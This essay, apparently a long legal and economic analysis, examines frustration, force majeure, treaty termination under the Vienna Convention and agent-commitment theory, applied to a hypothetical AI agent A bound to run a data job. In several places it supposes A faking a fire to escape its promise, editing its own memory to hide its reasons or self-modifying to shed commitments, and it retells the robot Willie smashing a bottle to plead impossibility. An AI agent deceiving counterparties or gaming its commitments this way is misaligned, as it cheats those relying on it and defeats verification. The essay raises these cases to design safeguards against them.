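In October 1956, a shipping company agreed to carry wheat for the American government from the US Gulf coast to Iran for about $306,000. The ship was at sea when Egypt blocked the Suez Canal, so it went round the Cape of Good Hope, which added roughly 3,000 miles to a 10,000-mile voyage. The company asked the government for another $43,972. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim in *Transatlantic Financing Corporation v. United States of America* (1966). The court agreed that the closure was unexpected and that the contract hadn't clearly placed the risk on either side.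 But the wheat and the ship could withstand the longer journey, and an extra cost of about 14% was too small to make the voyage impracticable. English judges decided similar Suez cases the same way.

The company delivered the wheat before it sued. The court said that a promisor need not stop work to bring a claim, because such a rule would encourage people to leave promises unfulfilled. An agent unsure whether it is excused could likewise finish the job and argue about the money afterwards.

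A similar but larger claim failed after Brexit. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), a European Union agency, had a 25-year lease on offices in London, with no right to end it early. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the EU ordered the agency to move to Amsterdam, and it faced paying rent on two headquarters until 2039. Its London rent and service charges came to 17.7 million euros in 2017. In *Canary Wharf v. EMA* (2019), the High Court of England and Wales held that Brexit would not make performance of the lease "radically different" from what the parties had agreed.

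Mr Justice Marcus Smith accepted that the parties could not reasonably have foreseen Brexit when they committed themselves in 2011. But they could foresee that something might force the agency out during the 25 years, and the lease allowed it to transfer or sublet the offices if it left for any reason. The agency had asked for a break clause that would have let it leave early. The landlord refused, and offered generous rent terms in return for the full 25 years. Releasing the agency would have given it, for free, the early exit it had given up in exchange for better rent terms.

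Schwartz (2022), in *Frustration, the MAC Clause, and COVID-19*, found that American courts had almost always rejected the frustration defence in pandemic cases, even though governments had ordered restaurants and shops to close while their rent was still due. The exception was *Caffé Nero*, in which a Massachusetts court excused a restaurant from paying rent while the state banned indoor service. Many cases were still undecided when Schwartz wrote. New York courts were especially strict, and held that financial hardship was no excuse even if it led to bankruptcy.

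Relief was already rare in 1960, when a study cited by Weiskopf found only 29 published American decisions granting it for frustration of purpose. Such counts probably understate how often people escape their contracts, because they leave out disputes that parties settle without a judge. Gibbs-Kneller points out that a seller may accept a lower price rather than pay for a lawsuit, even one it would probably win. AI agents that can't easily go to court may settle even more often.

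### What happens after a successful claim?

In England, frustration ends the whole contract automatically, even if neither party wants it to. A judge cannot keep the contract going on different terms. The Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943 covers money and benefits that have already changed hands. Someone who paid in advance can recover the payment, but the court may let the other side keep enough to cover some or all of its expenses. American law also generally requires a party to pay for any benefit it has received.

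Suppose again that 60 of the price is for the remaining work, and that A has spent 10 preparing for it. If a fire frustrated the contract, an English court could make A return the full 60 or let A keep up to 10 of it.

This refund greatly reduces the reward for inventing an excuse. If A had spent nothing and the remaining work would cost 40, A would lose 20 by pretending that a fire had stopped it, because it would save 40 but have to return 60. If the work would cost 95, A would gain 35 by being excused. But it would gain 25 by openly breaking the contract and paying B damages of 70, the value of the missing work. A would therefore gain only 10 more by lying, which is the profit B had expected to make. This assumes that someone can make A pay.

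A successful claim may release the promisor only in part. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller who can still supply some of the goods must divide them fairly among its customers and promptly notify those customers of the shortage.

The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, a set of model rules that parties can adopt, let a party ask to renegotiate a contract in cases of "hardship" (Articles 6.2.1 to 6.2.3). Hardship occurs when an event fundamentally alters the balance of the contract, either by raising the party's cost of performance or by reducing the value of what it receives. The event must also have been beyond the party's control, and the party must not have accepted the risk of it or been reasonably able to take it into account. If renegotiation fails, a court may end the contract or change its terms to restore the balance.

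Asking to renegotiate does not by itself entitle a party to stop work. A would have to keep running B's job during the talks, so it couldn't use a weak claim of hardship to pause the job. The drawback is that a judge may rewrite the parties' bargain. English judges can't do this, and American judges very rarely do.

### Written force majeure clauses

Many contracts set their own rules through a force majeure clause, which lists events, such as war, flood or strikes, that excuse a party from performing. The clause usually also sets out what happens next. For example, it might suspend the work during a flood, require notice within two days and let either side end the contract after three months. It can cover events that the parties expect, and it can apply when performance is merely delayed or more difficult. The English doctrine of frustration is much less flexible, because it either ends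 the contract or leaves it unchanged.

Even when a contract has a written release clause, a court decides what it covers. In *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets* (1987), New York's highest court held that such a clause will ordinarily excuse a party only if it specifically includes the event that occurred. The clause in that case didn't mention insurance, so a tenant who could no longer obtain liability insurance was not excused.

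Courts can also enforce a clause more firmly than seems sensible. In *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024), a contract required payment in US dollars, and American sanctions threatened to delay the payments. The force majeure clause covered only events that the affected party could not overcome with reasonable efforts. The customer offered to pay in euros and cover any conversion costs, but the shipowner refused and stopped providing ships. The UK Supreme Court sided with the shipowner because reasonable efforts did not include accepting something other than what the contract promised. The judges wanted businesses to be able to tell at once whether a clause applied. Two software agents would need the same certainty, but here it allowed the shipowner to stop work over a problem that the customer had offered to solve.

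If a force majeure clause doesn't cover an event, a party may try to invoke the doctrine of frustration instead. Schwartz reports that American courts disagree about whether including such a clause rules this out, and argues that a typical one does not.

Some clauses set a lower threshold for release than the general law does. When one company agrees to buy another, the contract often lets the buyer withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse change" before the sale is complete. Schwartz describes this as a looser version of frustration, since the target need only lose a material part of its value rather than nearly all of it. But courts in Delaware, the most important American state for company law, did not find such a change until *Akorn v. Fresenius* in 2018. Judges are evidently reluctant to release people even under clauses the parties wrote themselves, at least when the wording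 is vague.

### Who should bear the risk?

The best-known economic explanation of these rules comes from Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield's *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law* (1977). They argue that a court should place each risk on the "superior risk bearer", the party that could have dealt with it more cheaply. This may be the party better able to prevent the event. If neither can prevent it at a reasonable cost, it may be the party better able to insure against it, either because that party can estimate the event's likelihood and the harm it would do, or because it can spread the loss over many contracts. The promisor should pay damages if it is the superior risk bearer, and the court should excuse it if the promisee is.

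The reasoning is that the parties would probably have chosen this arrangement themselves, because it leaves more for them to share. A court that applies it saves them from negotiating about every remote possibility. The court in the Suez case had already argued similarly that shipowners were in the best position to work out the cost of another route and to insure against war.

The theory gives a less definite answer for A and B. A knows more about the chance of a fire and can keep a second set of machines ready. B knows how much harm a missed night would do and may be able to keep a spare copy of yesterday's results. A court would have to compare costs that neither side has much reason to report honestly. In a 2003 review of economic work on contract law, Eric Posner argued more generally that its recommendations often depend on facts that courts can't find out.

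George Triantis (1992) disputed that courts need to fill gaps at all. People who sign an oil contract may never think of a particular accident that would cut off supply, but they know that the price of oil may rise. A fixed price therefore already allocates the risk of an increase, whatever causes it. On this view, A accepted the risk of a cost of 95 even if nobody could have imagined the cause. Andrew Kull (1991) similarly thought that courts should often leave unexpected gains and losses where they fall.

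Dagan and Somech accept that well-advised companies may think about contracts as Triantis describes, but they argue that contract law should start from individual people, who need to be able to make binding plans and to change course when a basic assumption fails. This is a good reason to be lenient towards a person whose life a contract has unexpectedly taken over, but a weaker reason to release A, unless A also has a life of its own to plan.

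### When an exit leaves no promise

Courts can also find that a written release condition is so broad that there was never a contract. If A says "I will run the job every night unless I decide not to", A has promised nothing, because anything it does is consistent with that statement. American lawyers call this an illusory promise. It can't support a contract, so if B promised to pay in return, B isn't bound either.

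The classic example is *Strong v. Sheffield* (1895). A woman guaranteed her husband's debt, and in return the lender said he would not demand the money until he wanted it. New York's highest court held that her guarantee was unenforceable because the lender was free to demand payment the next day and so had given up nothing.

A small restriction can turn such words into a real promise. In *Laclede Gas v. Amoco* (1975), a buyer of propane could cancel each year by giving 30 days' notice, while the seller had no similar right. A federal appeals court upheld the contract because the buyer had to wait for the right date and give notice. An exit fee should have the same effect if it is more than a token sum, since A would then have promised either to do the work or to pay.

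A release condition may depend on the promisor's own opinion. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer agreed to buy land for a shopping centre if he could sign tenants to leases that satisfied him. The seller backed out, arguing that the developer had promised nothing. The Supreme Court of California disagreed, because the developer had to judge the leases in good faith and could not reject them merely because he no longer wanted the land.

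Under a clause that frees A "if performance becomes unreasonable", a court could still require A to judge honestly what is reasonable, so A could not leave at will. This protection is only partial, because B would have to prove that A's judgment was dishonest. In a dispute between people, letters or witnesses may help prove this. If A can edit its own memory, there may be no reliable record of why it decided to stop.

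### Contracts formed by software

All of these tests refer to what the parties knew, assumed or intended, which is harder to establish when software made the contract. In the leading case, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted, although the case concerned a mistake at the time of contracting rather than a later change of circumstances.

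Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017, a fault cut Quoine's system off from outside price data, and most of the orders on the exchange disappeared. Quoine's software then began to close the positions of some customers who had traded with borrowed money, which meant buying ether at the best price on offer. B2C2's program had a fallback price of about 250 times the market rate for times when the exchange had too few orders, and Quoine's software bought at that price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

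Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. No human at B2C2 had known about the trades as they happened. Four of the five judges reasoned that because the programs were deterministic, always responding to the same inputs in the same way, the court should look at what B2C2's programmer knew. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the trades would be void if the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and had acted to take advantage of this. The court considered the programmer's knowledge from the writing of the program until the trade. The programmer had not planned to exploit such a mistake, so Quoine was liable for reversing the trades.

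Lord Mance disagreed and didn't think the programmer's earlier state of mind should settle the matter. Singapore Law Review's *Algorithmic Contracts* describes his view that a court could set a contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

A court that extended the majority's approach to decide whether a fire excused A might ask what the people behind A and B had assumed about the data centre, but those people may never have heard of the data job. A language-model agent can negotiate terms that its designers didn't anticipate, and may respond differently to the same request on different days. The trial judge in *Quoine* left open how the law should treat artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind of its own. Lord Mance's test is better suited to such agents because a court applying it doesn't have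 to identify the right human and work out what they thought.

Later authorities have mostly dealt with who is responsible for what software says and does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which countries are free to adopt as they wish, generally attributes an automated system's actions to whoever uses the system to take them. It also offers a rule that would stop B from relying on an action by A if A's operator could not reasonably have expected it and B knew, or should have known, that the operator did not expect it. That rule might release the operator from a bizarre promise, but not from an ordinary one that later became expensive to keep.

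## When may a state leave a treaty because circumstances have changed?

If a company breaks a contract, the other side can usually sue without the company's consent. But a state can usually take another state to an international court only if both have consented, and no police force will enforce the judgment. States have still developed rules about when a treaty stops binding them.

The basic rule is *pacta sunt servanda*, Latin for "agreements must be kept". Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets out general treaty law, requires states to perform in good faith every treaty in force. The exception is *rebus sic stantibus*, "things standing thus", which applies Seneca's condition, that things are still as they were, to states. The Convention calls this exception a fundamental change of circumstances.

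Many treaties have no end date. Without an exception for changed circumstances, a government might be stuck for a century with terms that no longer make sense, and would probably end up breaking them. But circumstances always change after a treaty is signed, so a loose exception would free any state that wanted to leave. In 1870 Russia announced that it would stop obeying the limits on its Black Sea fleet in the 1856 Treaty of Paris, partly because circumstances had changed. The other powers insisted that no state could release itself in this way, and then signed a new treaty that removed the limits.

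### The conditions in Article 62

Article 62 of the Convention bars a state from relying on a change of circumstances unless the change passes several tests.

The change must be fundamental, and the parties must not have foreseen it when they made the treaty. A's cost of 95 would not qualify, under this rule or in contract law, because both sides knew it was possible.

The old circumstances must also have been an essential basis of the parties' consent. As with the "basic assumption" in American contract law, one side's private reason for signing isn't enough.

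Finally, the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. This test concerns what the state still has to do, rather than what it gets in return. Suppose B still owed A some of the price when the organisers cancelled the festival that B needed the data for. The job would be useless to B, but B's obligation to pay a fixed sum would be unchanged. On a literal reading, Article 62 wouldn't help B.

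Even if a change passes these tests, a state can't rely on it in two situations. The first is when the treaty establishes a boundary, since reopening borders whenever circumstances changed could start wars. The second is when the change results from the state's own breach of the treaty, or of another international obligation it owes to a party to the treaty. The second exclusion would stop A from wrecking its own servers and then using their loss as an excuse, if wrecking them broke a duty to B. It might not cover an agent that retrained itself for another purpose and lost the ability to do the job, unless its promise required it to keep that ability.

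A state that meets all the conditions may ask to end the treaty, withdraw from it or suspend it. Unlike a frustrated contract in England, the treaty doesn't end automatically.

### Notice, objection and settlement

Articles 65 to 68 set out what the state must do next:

1. It notifies the other parties of what it intends to do and why.
2. It waits at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency.
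3. If nobody objects, it carries out its plan by sending a formal document. Unless the head of state, head of government or foreign minister has signed it, the other parties may ask for proof of the sender's authority.
4. If another party objects, they all have to seek a peaceful settlement, for example through negotiation, mediation, arbitration or a court.
5. If they haven't settled within 12 months of the objection, any of them can start conciliation, in which a panel hears the arguments and recommends a solution.

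The state can revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. A state that has stopped performing without notice can still give notice later, in reply to a complaint, which weakens the incentive to warn anyone first.

The panel's recommendation doesn't bind anyone, and the Convention doesn't specify what happens if a party rejects it. This gap worried governments from the start. In the drafting debates of the International Law Commission (1966), the United Nations body that prepared the text, one speaker objected that the rule on changed circumstances did not provide for adjudication, a point seven governments had raised. In comments collected by AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African states that advises on international law, Turkey complained that the draft was unbalanced because it offered a new way out of treaties without compulsory adjudication. The eventual compromise was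 compulsory conciliation with a non-binding result.

The commentary to the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* explains that termination frees the parties from further performance but leaves intact the rights and obligations they have already acquired by carrying out the treaty. If they only suspend the treaty, they must not do anything that would make it impossible to resume. An agent would need a similar rule. If a fire suspended A's duty for a week, A should not use that week to delete the code or instructions it would need to start again.

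### Iceland's fishing limits

In 1961 Britain and Iceland settled a dispute over fishing. Britain accepted that Iceland could reserve the waters within 12 nautical miles of its coast for its own boats, and British boats were to leave those waters over three years. Iceland openly wanted a wider zone, and it promised to give Britain six months' notice of any extension. They agreed that either country could refer a dispute about an extension to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court.

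Ten years later Iceland announced that it would extend its fishing limit to 50 miles, and Britain went to the Court. Iceland refused to appear. Its foreign minister wrote that the 1961 agreement had ended, that ever-increasing fishing had changed the circumstances, and that the vital interests of Iceland's people were at stake.

In the *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (1973), the International Court of Justice decided only whether Iceland still had to let the Court decide the dispute. The judges held by 14 votes to one that it did.

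Iceland's prime minister had suggested that opinion about the law had changed. Many states, including Britain, now claimed 12 miles, so Iceland had in effect made a promise in return for something it could now have without one. The judges answered that the agreement was also meant to provide a way of testing later claims, and that this purpose hadn't changed. Iceland had also already benefited from the agreement, since British boats had left the 12-mile zone. The judges thought it would be especially wrong to let a state keep such benefits and drop what it had promised in exchange. A is in the same position as Iceland once B has paid.

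The argument about fishing was more serious. The judges mentioned the traditional view that a change is fundamental if it endangers a state's existence or vital development, and nobody disputed that Iceland depended on its fish. But they didn't have to decide whether the change was that grave, because although it might help to justify a wider fishing zone, Iceland's duty to let the Court rule on that zone "remained precisely what it was in 1961".

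So a promise to accept a judge can survive a change that might end the promise it accompanies. If A and B name a third agent to decide whether the data centre has burned down, A can't claim that the fire also ended their agreement to let that agent decide.

Britain gained little from winning its case. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that Iceland could not impose its 50-mile fishing limit on British boats, but Iceland didn't accept the ruling and claimed a 200-mile limit the next year. Britain accepted the 200-mile limit in 1976, after collisions between Icelandic patrol boats and British warships.

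### The dams on the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia, both under communist rule, signed a treaty to build a linked system of dams, locks and power stations at Gabčíkovo, now in Slovakia, and Nagymaros in Hungary, and to share the costs and electricity equally. By the spring of 1989 the dam at Gabčíkovo was 85% complete, but many Hungarians feared that the project would damage the environment. Hungary stopped work at Nagymaros that May and abandoned the site in October. Czechoslovakia then began building a substitute that could divert the river without Hungary's help. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end six days later. Czechoslovakia dammed the river that October, and the new works took 80 to 90% of its water.

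In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project*, the International Court of Justice (1997) held that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty. Hungary had pointed to several changes since 1977, which the judges considered both separately and together:

| Change | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| The end of communism and of the planned economy | Not closely enough tied to the treaty's aims, which were electricity, flood control and navigation |
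| Lower expected profits | Not shown to have fallen far enough to transform the obligations radically |
| New environmental knowledge and law | Not completely unforeseen, and the treaty already allowed the parties to adapt their plans |

The judges added that the negative wording of Article 62 reserves the plea for exceptional cases.

The last row of the table matters to anyone drafting a promise. The treaty had general clauses on water quality and nature, which the parties were supposed to turn into specific measures by negotiation. The judges treated this flexibility as a reason not to let Hungary leave. That seems right in principle, since a party that can ask for an adjustment has less need to leave. The flexibility was of little use to Hungary, whose negotiations had failed, although the judges didn't blame Czechoslovakia alone for that.

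"Completely unforeseen" is also a very demanding standard, and it still matters. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* cites this part of the judgment in discussing whether a country could use changed circumstances to escape a clause that keeps protecting energy investors after the country leaves the treaty.

Hungary's other arguments also failed. It said that an ecological emergency had made the treaty impossible to accept. The judges replied that a state of necessity can excuse a failure to perform while it lasts, but it does not end the treaty, and the duty to perform resumes afterwards. Impossibility under Article 61 requires the permanent disappearance or destruction of something indispensable to the treaty, and the states that negotiated the Convention had declined to extend this to serious financial difficulties. In any case, if joint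 operation was no longer possible, that was originally because Hungary had not done its share of the work.

Hungary also accused Czechoslovakia of breaking the treaty first. But Hungary gave notice of termination five months before Czechoslovakia diverted the river, and building the substitute was not yet a breach. The judges found the diversion unlawful, but it was a response to Hungary's wrongful conduct. The treaty remained in force even though both states had broken it. The judges feared the effect on other treaties if either side could abandon years of expensive joint work because both had broken the agreement. The same danger exists between A and B if each can treat the other's latest lapse as releasing it from its promise.

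### A plea that succeeded

The plea of changed circumstances succeeded in *A. Racke* (1998), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Communities. In 1980 the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had agreed to charge lower customs duties on goods from Yugoslavia, including wine. In November 1991, with Yugoslavia at war, the Community suspended the agreement immediately. Racke, a company that imported wine from Kosovo into Germany, was billed the full duty and argued that the suspension was unlawful.

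The judges upheld it. The agreement was meant to promote broad cooperation, which required peace in Yugoslavia and institutions that could carry it out across the country. Racke pointed out that the Community could still have charged the lower duty. The judges accepted this but held that performance did not have to be impossible, and that there was no point in encouraging trade with a country that was breaking up.

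This is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 62. Charging less duty on wine was no greater burden in 1991 than in 1980. For much the same reason, the German court that referred the case had doubted that the obligations had radically changed. The reasoning is closer to frustration of purpose, as in *Krell v. Henry*.

*Racke* is also weaker evidence of what a neutral judge would accept than the other two cases are. The Community's own court decided it, and Yugoslavia was not a party. Because the rules were complex and imprecise, the judges asked only whether the Community had made a "manifest" error in applying them.

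The judges were also lenient about procedure. The Community had warned in October that it would act if a ceasefire failed, but it had not given the three months' notice required by Article 65. The Community had not joined the Convention, and the judges held that Article 65's specific steps were not part of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. In the Danube case, both sides had accepted that Articles 65 to 67 at least generally reflected customary law, and the International Court of Justice linked those articles to a duty of good faith.

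The Community didn't need the doctrine to leave, because the agreement let either side withdraw on six months' notice. Pleading changed circumstances let it act about six months sooner. If it had instead given notice in November 1991, the agreement would have stayed in force until May 1992. Racke declared its wine for sale on 7 May, so it would probably have paid the lower duty.

### How far do states resemble AI agents?

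Hungary stopped work without a ruling that it was entitled to. It relied on its own judgment of its excuse, and Czechoslovakia, which thought the excuse worthless, acted on that view. Hungary tried to bring the dispute to the International Court of Justice in October 1992, but admitted that the Court could not hear the case without Czechoslovakia's consent. The case went ahead only after Hungary and the new state of Slovakia signed a special agreement in 1993, and judgment came eight years after the first stoppage. Two software agents with no common judge would be in a similar position if A stopped work and blamed a fire. Britain had a judge for its dispute with Iceland because it had insisted on one in 1961, when Iceland still wanted something from it.

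A change of government is also something like self-modification for a state. In 1990 a new Hungarian government called the project a mistake, but the treaty bound it as much as it had bound the communists. By the same reasoning, A could not escape its promise by showing that it had stopped valuing what it agreed to after an update.

Cases where one party is replaced are harder to deal with. Hungary argued that the treaty had lapsed when Czechoslovakia ceased to exist at the end of 1992. The judges held that the treaty bound Slovakia, because its rights and duties were attached to a particular stretch of the Danube. A data job isn't attached to any territory, so this reasoning gives B no claim against a new agent that takes over from A.

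In other respects states are much easier to hold to their word than AI agents. There are only about 200 of them, and a government that invents an excuse will still have to deal with the others next year. An operator could start thousands of agents in an afternoon, and B might never meet A again. States also change slowly and mostly in public. Three years passed between Hungary's first stoppage and its notice of termination, and Czechoslovakia could follow the resolutions and negotiations along the way, whereas A could change between one night's job and the next. A state also can't avoid its obligations by renaming itself, copying itself or moving elsewhere, as an agent might.

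The Convention's three-month notice period would also need to change for agents, because A's entire job lasts about that long. The period might have to be an hour or a day, depending on how quickly B could check A's explanation and find someone else to run the job that night.

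## Can an agent write its exit conditions in advance?

By 1990, computer scientists had written exit conditions for artificial agents that look much like the ones judges had developed. *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) describes an agent's commitment to a goal by stating when the agent may drop it.

### When an agent may drop a goal

Suppose that an agent has a goal, p, and a reason for it, q. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, define a "persistent goal" as one that the agent believes it has not yet achieved, wants to achieve, and keeps wanting to achieve until it believes that:

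- p is true;
- p will never be true; or
- q is false.

In A's case, p might be "tonight's output exists by morning" and q might be "B needs the output to forecast ticket sales for the festival". Once the output exists, A has performed. If a fire makes the output impossible, A may drop the goal, just as Caldwell was released when the music hall burnt down. If the organisers cancel the festival, q becomes false and A may drop the goal even though it could still run the job. This last case corresponds to frustration of purpose.

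Courts are stricter, though. A judge would want proof of the fire, whereas A only has to believe in it. The reason q can also be any reason the agent has. If A is running the job to get B's money, it has no reason to continue once B has paid. As in *Krell v. Henry*, a reason that only one side had in mind shouldn't be enough, so A and B would have to agree on q when they make the promise.

*Beliefs, Desires and Intentions*, a set of lecture slides by Payne (2017), quotes Cohen and Levesque's best-known illustration, the story of a household robot called Willie. Willie agrees to fetch a beer, then decides to do something else. The manufacturer makes it more committed, and it now brings the beer even after its owner has said "never mind". After the manufacturer adjusts it again, Willie picks up the owner's last beer, deliberately smashes the bottle and says that its commitment has become impossible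 to achieve. A list of dropping conditions therefore needs a rule about fault, like the one in contract law.

### Telling the other side

An agent can have a good reason to drop a goal and still harm someone who was relying on it. Levesque and colleagues imagine one driver leading another home. If the leader realises that he doesn't know the way, he has to give up, but nothing in his commitment stops him from speeding off without a word. Because this could happen, the follower may misread an odd turn as a sign that the leader has given up.

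Levesque and colleagues propose that a joint commitment ends only when both agents believe it is over, each knows that the other believes it, and so on without limit. They call this mutual belief. An agent that achieves the goal, or privately discovers that it is impossible, stops pursuing it but must then try to let its partner know. Levesque and colleagues suggest that this is why contracts usually require something concrete that one side can show the other.

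The theory assumes that agents can always reach mutual belief. Jennings's *Commitments and conventions* (1993) points out that they can't if messages may get lost or arrive at uncertain times. A fire that destroys A's servers may also destroy A's means of telling B. Levesque and colleagues suggest using the reason q as an "escape clause", for example by making the commitment depend on an expiry date. A and B both have clocks, so each would know, without hearing from the other, that the date had passed.

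Jennings separated commitments from the rules for reconsidering them, which he called conventions. A convention lists the reasons for reviewing a commitment and what the agent should do next. One of his examples uses Cohen and Levesque's three reasons. An agent that gives up a commitment must inform every agent whose work strongly depends on it. If the network has spare capacity, it must also inform those whose work depends on it weakly. B's work would depend strongly on the commitment if B had no other source for the output.

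Jennings thought that both agents should ideally know the convention in advance, and should negotiate if one rejects the other's proposal. This makes a convention very similar to a release condition, although some conventions only require the agent to consider dropping the commitment.

He also reports experiments from 1991 in which Kinny and Georgeff varied how readily agents reconsidered their plans. Agents that never reconsidered performed best, and the most cautious agents performed worst. Those agents had only their own plans to consider, so the experiments don't show what would be best for B. But they suggest that A may lose little by agreeing to a short list of exit conditions rather than reconsidering its promise every night.

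### The case against listing events

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) uses the term "contingency contract" for a contract whose obligations depend on future events. Sandholm and Lesser accept that such contracts can benefit both sides and enable deals the parties would otherwise refuse, but they identify three major problems, especially when self-interested software agents do the negotiating.

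One difficulty with writing exit conditions in advance is that the people behind an agent often don't know everything that might happen, and programming what they do know may be slow and error-prone. A language model makes it easier to list possible events, but it may still miss the one that occurs.

The effect of one event may depend on which others have happened, so the contract may need a separate rule for each combination. For example, A might cope with losing its data centre or its backup supplier, but not both. Each event that may or may not happen doubles the number of combinations, so a list of ten events gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a list of 20 gives more than a million.

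The remaining problem is that sometimes only one side can observe an event, and that side may lie about it. Suppose a clause frees A without payment if the remaining work would cost it more than 70. If A reported its costs honestly, this clause would produce the best possible average gain, 24.5. But B can't see A's costs, so even if the work would cost only 10, A can save that 10 by reporting a cost of 71.

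Sandholm and Lesser conclude that a contingency contract needs an event verification mechanism that nobody can manipulate and that isn't too complicated or expensive. They propose exit fees instead, which require no verification.

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties must do in every situation. Grossman and Hart (1986) argued that whoever owns an asset decides how to use it in situations the contract doesn't cover. A controls its servers and its own instructions, so any gap in the promise tends to favour A. Hart and Moore (1988) studied cases where both parties can see what has happened but can't prove it to a court. For example, B might know that A's output has become careless but have no measurement that would convince a judge.

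Maskin and Tirole (1999) replied that parties may not need to describe future events, as long as they can predict the possible costs and benefits. A and B could then write a condition about costs without mentioning fires or floods. However, the argument assumes that both sides can later observe those costs and benefits, and B can't observe A's costs.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this research to AI by comparing an AI system's reward function, which scores its behaviour, to an incomplete contract. If a robot's reward depends only on carrying boxes across a room, the robot has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. A human worker would walk around the vase even if nobody had mentioned it, because law and custom fill the gaps in human contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI systems that can fill gaps in the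 same way.

An agent with this ability wouldn't need a complete list of disasters, because it could ask what A and B would have agreed about a fire, as Mr Justice Blackburn did for Taylor and Caldwell. But A would be interpreting its own promise and might gain from the answer, which Blackburn did not.

### A clause for the data job

A practical clause can name a few events that outsiders can observe. It can also apply a single test of severity to any combination of events, since there are too many combinations to list.

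Suppose that 10 nights of the data job remain. Each is worth 7 to B, which has paid 6 for it. A and B might have agreed on the following clause when they made the promise:

1. **Event.** This clause applies on any night when fire, flood or an order from a public authority has closed A's data centre.
2. **Severity.** It frees A from that night's job only if replacement machines on an agreed public price list would cost more than 7.
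3. **No fault.** It does not apply if A, its operator or anyone acting for them caused the closure.
4. **Risks A keeps.** Higher running costs, mistaken estimates, better offers and changes to A's own goals, instructions or software do not free A, under this clause or any general excuse.
5. **Notice.** A must tell B within an hour of the closure. If A cannot send a message, an alert from one of the monitors in item 6 counts as notice.
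6. **Evidence.** The data centre's owner must sign a statement about the closure, and at least two of three independent monitors must have failed to reach the data centre.
7. **Decision.** C, an arbiter chosen in advance, decides whether the clause applies. A must run the job if it can until C has decided.
8. **What A owes.** A repays 6 for each night it misses, and gives B the files needed to run the job elsewhere.
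9. **Expiry.** The release ends when the data centre reopens, and the promise ends after night 90. B may ask C to reconsider the question of fault for another 60 days.

The period is 60 days because investigators may take weeks to find out how a fire began. The clause already lists the events that free A, but item 4 is there to stop A from claiming frustration or impracticability when the clause doesn't help it.

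In pseudocode, a simplified version of the clause might look like this:

```
for night in 1..90:                                # expiry
    if output_delivered(night): continue
    frees_A = (
        closure.cause in {fire, flood, order}      # event
        and replacement_price(night) > 7           # severity
        and owner_signed and monitors_down >= 2    # evidence
        and notice_delay <= 1 hour                 # notice
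        and C.finds_no_fault(A, closure)           # no fault, decided by C
    )
    if frees_A:
        A.repay(6); A.hand_over_files()            # owed on exit
    else:
        A.pay_damages()                            # includes all risks A keeps
```

A program can compare times, look up a price and count failed connections, but `C.finds_no_fault` may require someone to inspect a burnt building and read A's logs. B's figure of 7 also needs care, because if B exaggerated and said that each night was worth 10, A might have to rent machines for 9 to do work worth 7.

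### Testing the clause on three events

Suppose A normally spends 5 a night, including 2 on electricity. The table shows how the clause applies to a fire, a tripling of electricity prices and an offer of 15 a night for the same machines.

| What happens | Cost to A of continuing, per night | Does the clause free A? | Would A and B together be better off if A stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, with replacement machines at 9 | 9 | Yes, if A repays 6 | Yes |
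| Fire, with replacement machines at 5 | 5 | No | No |
| Electricity price triples | 9 | No | Yes |
| Another customer offers 15 | 15 in lost income | No | Yes |

The clause handles the fire well. If replacement machines cost 9 a night, A stops and returns 60 to B over the ten nights. B loses work worth 70, so it ends up 10 worse off than if A had performed. If the machines cost 5 a night, A has to rent them and still makes a profit of 1 a night. If investigators later find that A started the fire by overloading its power supply, A owes damages of 70, minus whatever it has already repaid.

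The electricity price is probably the easiest of these events to verify, because exchanges publish it. But A can protect itself by buying electricity in advance at a fixed price, and B can't see how much the job uses, so it makes sense for A to bear this risk. The drawback is that A has to spend 90 on work worth only 70 to B. They could reduce this problem by linking B's price to a published electricity index, but then B would bear some of the risk, which A is better able to manage.

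A small change in the facts can affect the result. If the government ordered data centres to close at night during the same electricity shortage, that would count as an order from a public authority. A would then be released from its promise if replacement machines cost more than 7, even though it would have lost money by staying open.

The better offer is harder to justify as an exit. Galliers (1988), as cited by Jennings, proposed letting agents drop a commitment when a conflicting option they rated more highly came up. This is reasonable for an agent's private plans, but in a promise to B it would mean that A stayed only until someone else offered more. B also couldn't easily tell whether the offer was real, since A might have asked a friendly agent to make it. Even so, A could give up the job, pay B the full 70 and still be better off, which is a good argument for letting A leave if it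 pays.

### Who can confirm the event?

Levesque and colleagues observe that international treaties usually depend on verification, because states need a way to settle their suspicions. Under the definition of joint commitment that Levesque and colleagues use, two agents that suspect each other don't have one. A and B may never trust each other much, so they need evidence that doesn't come from either of them.

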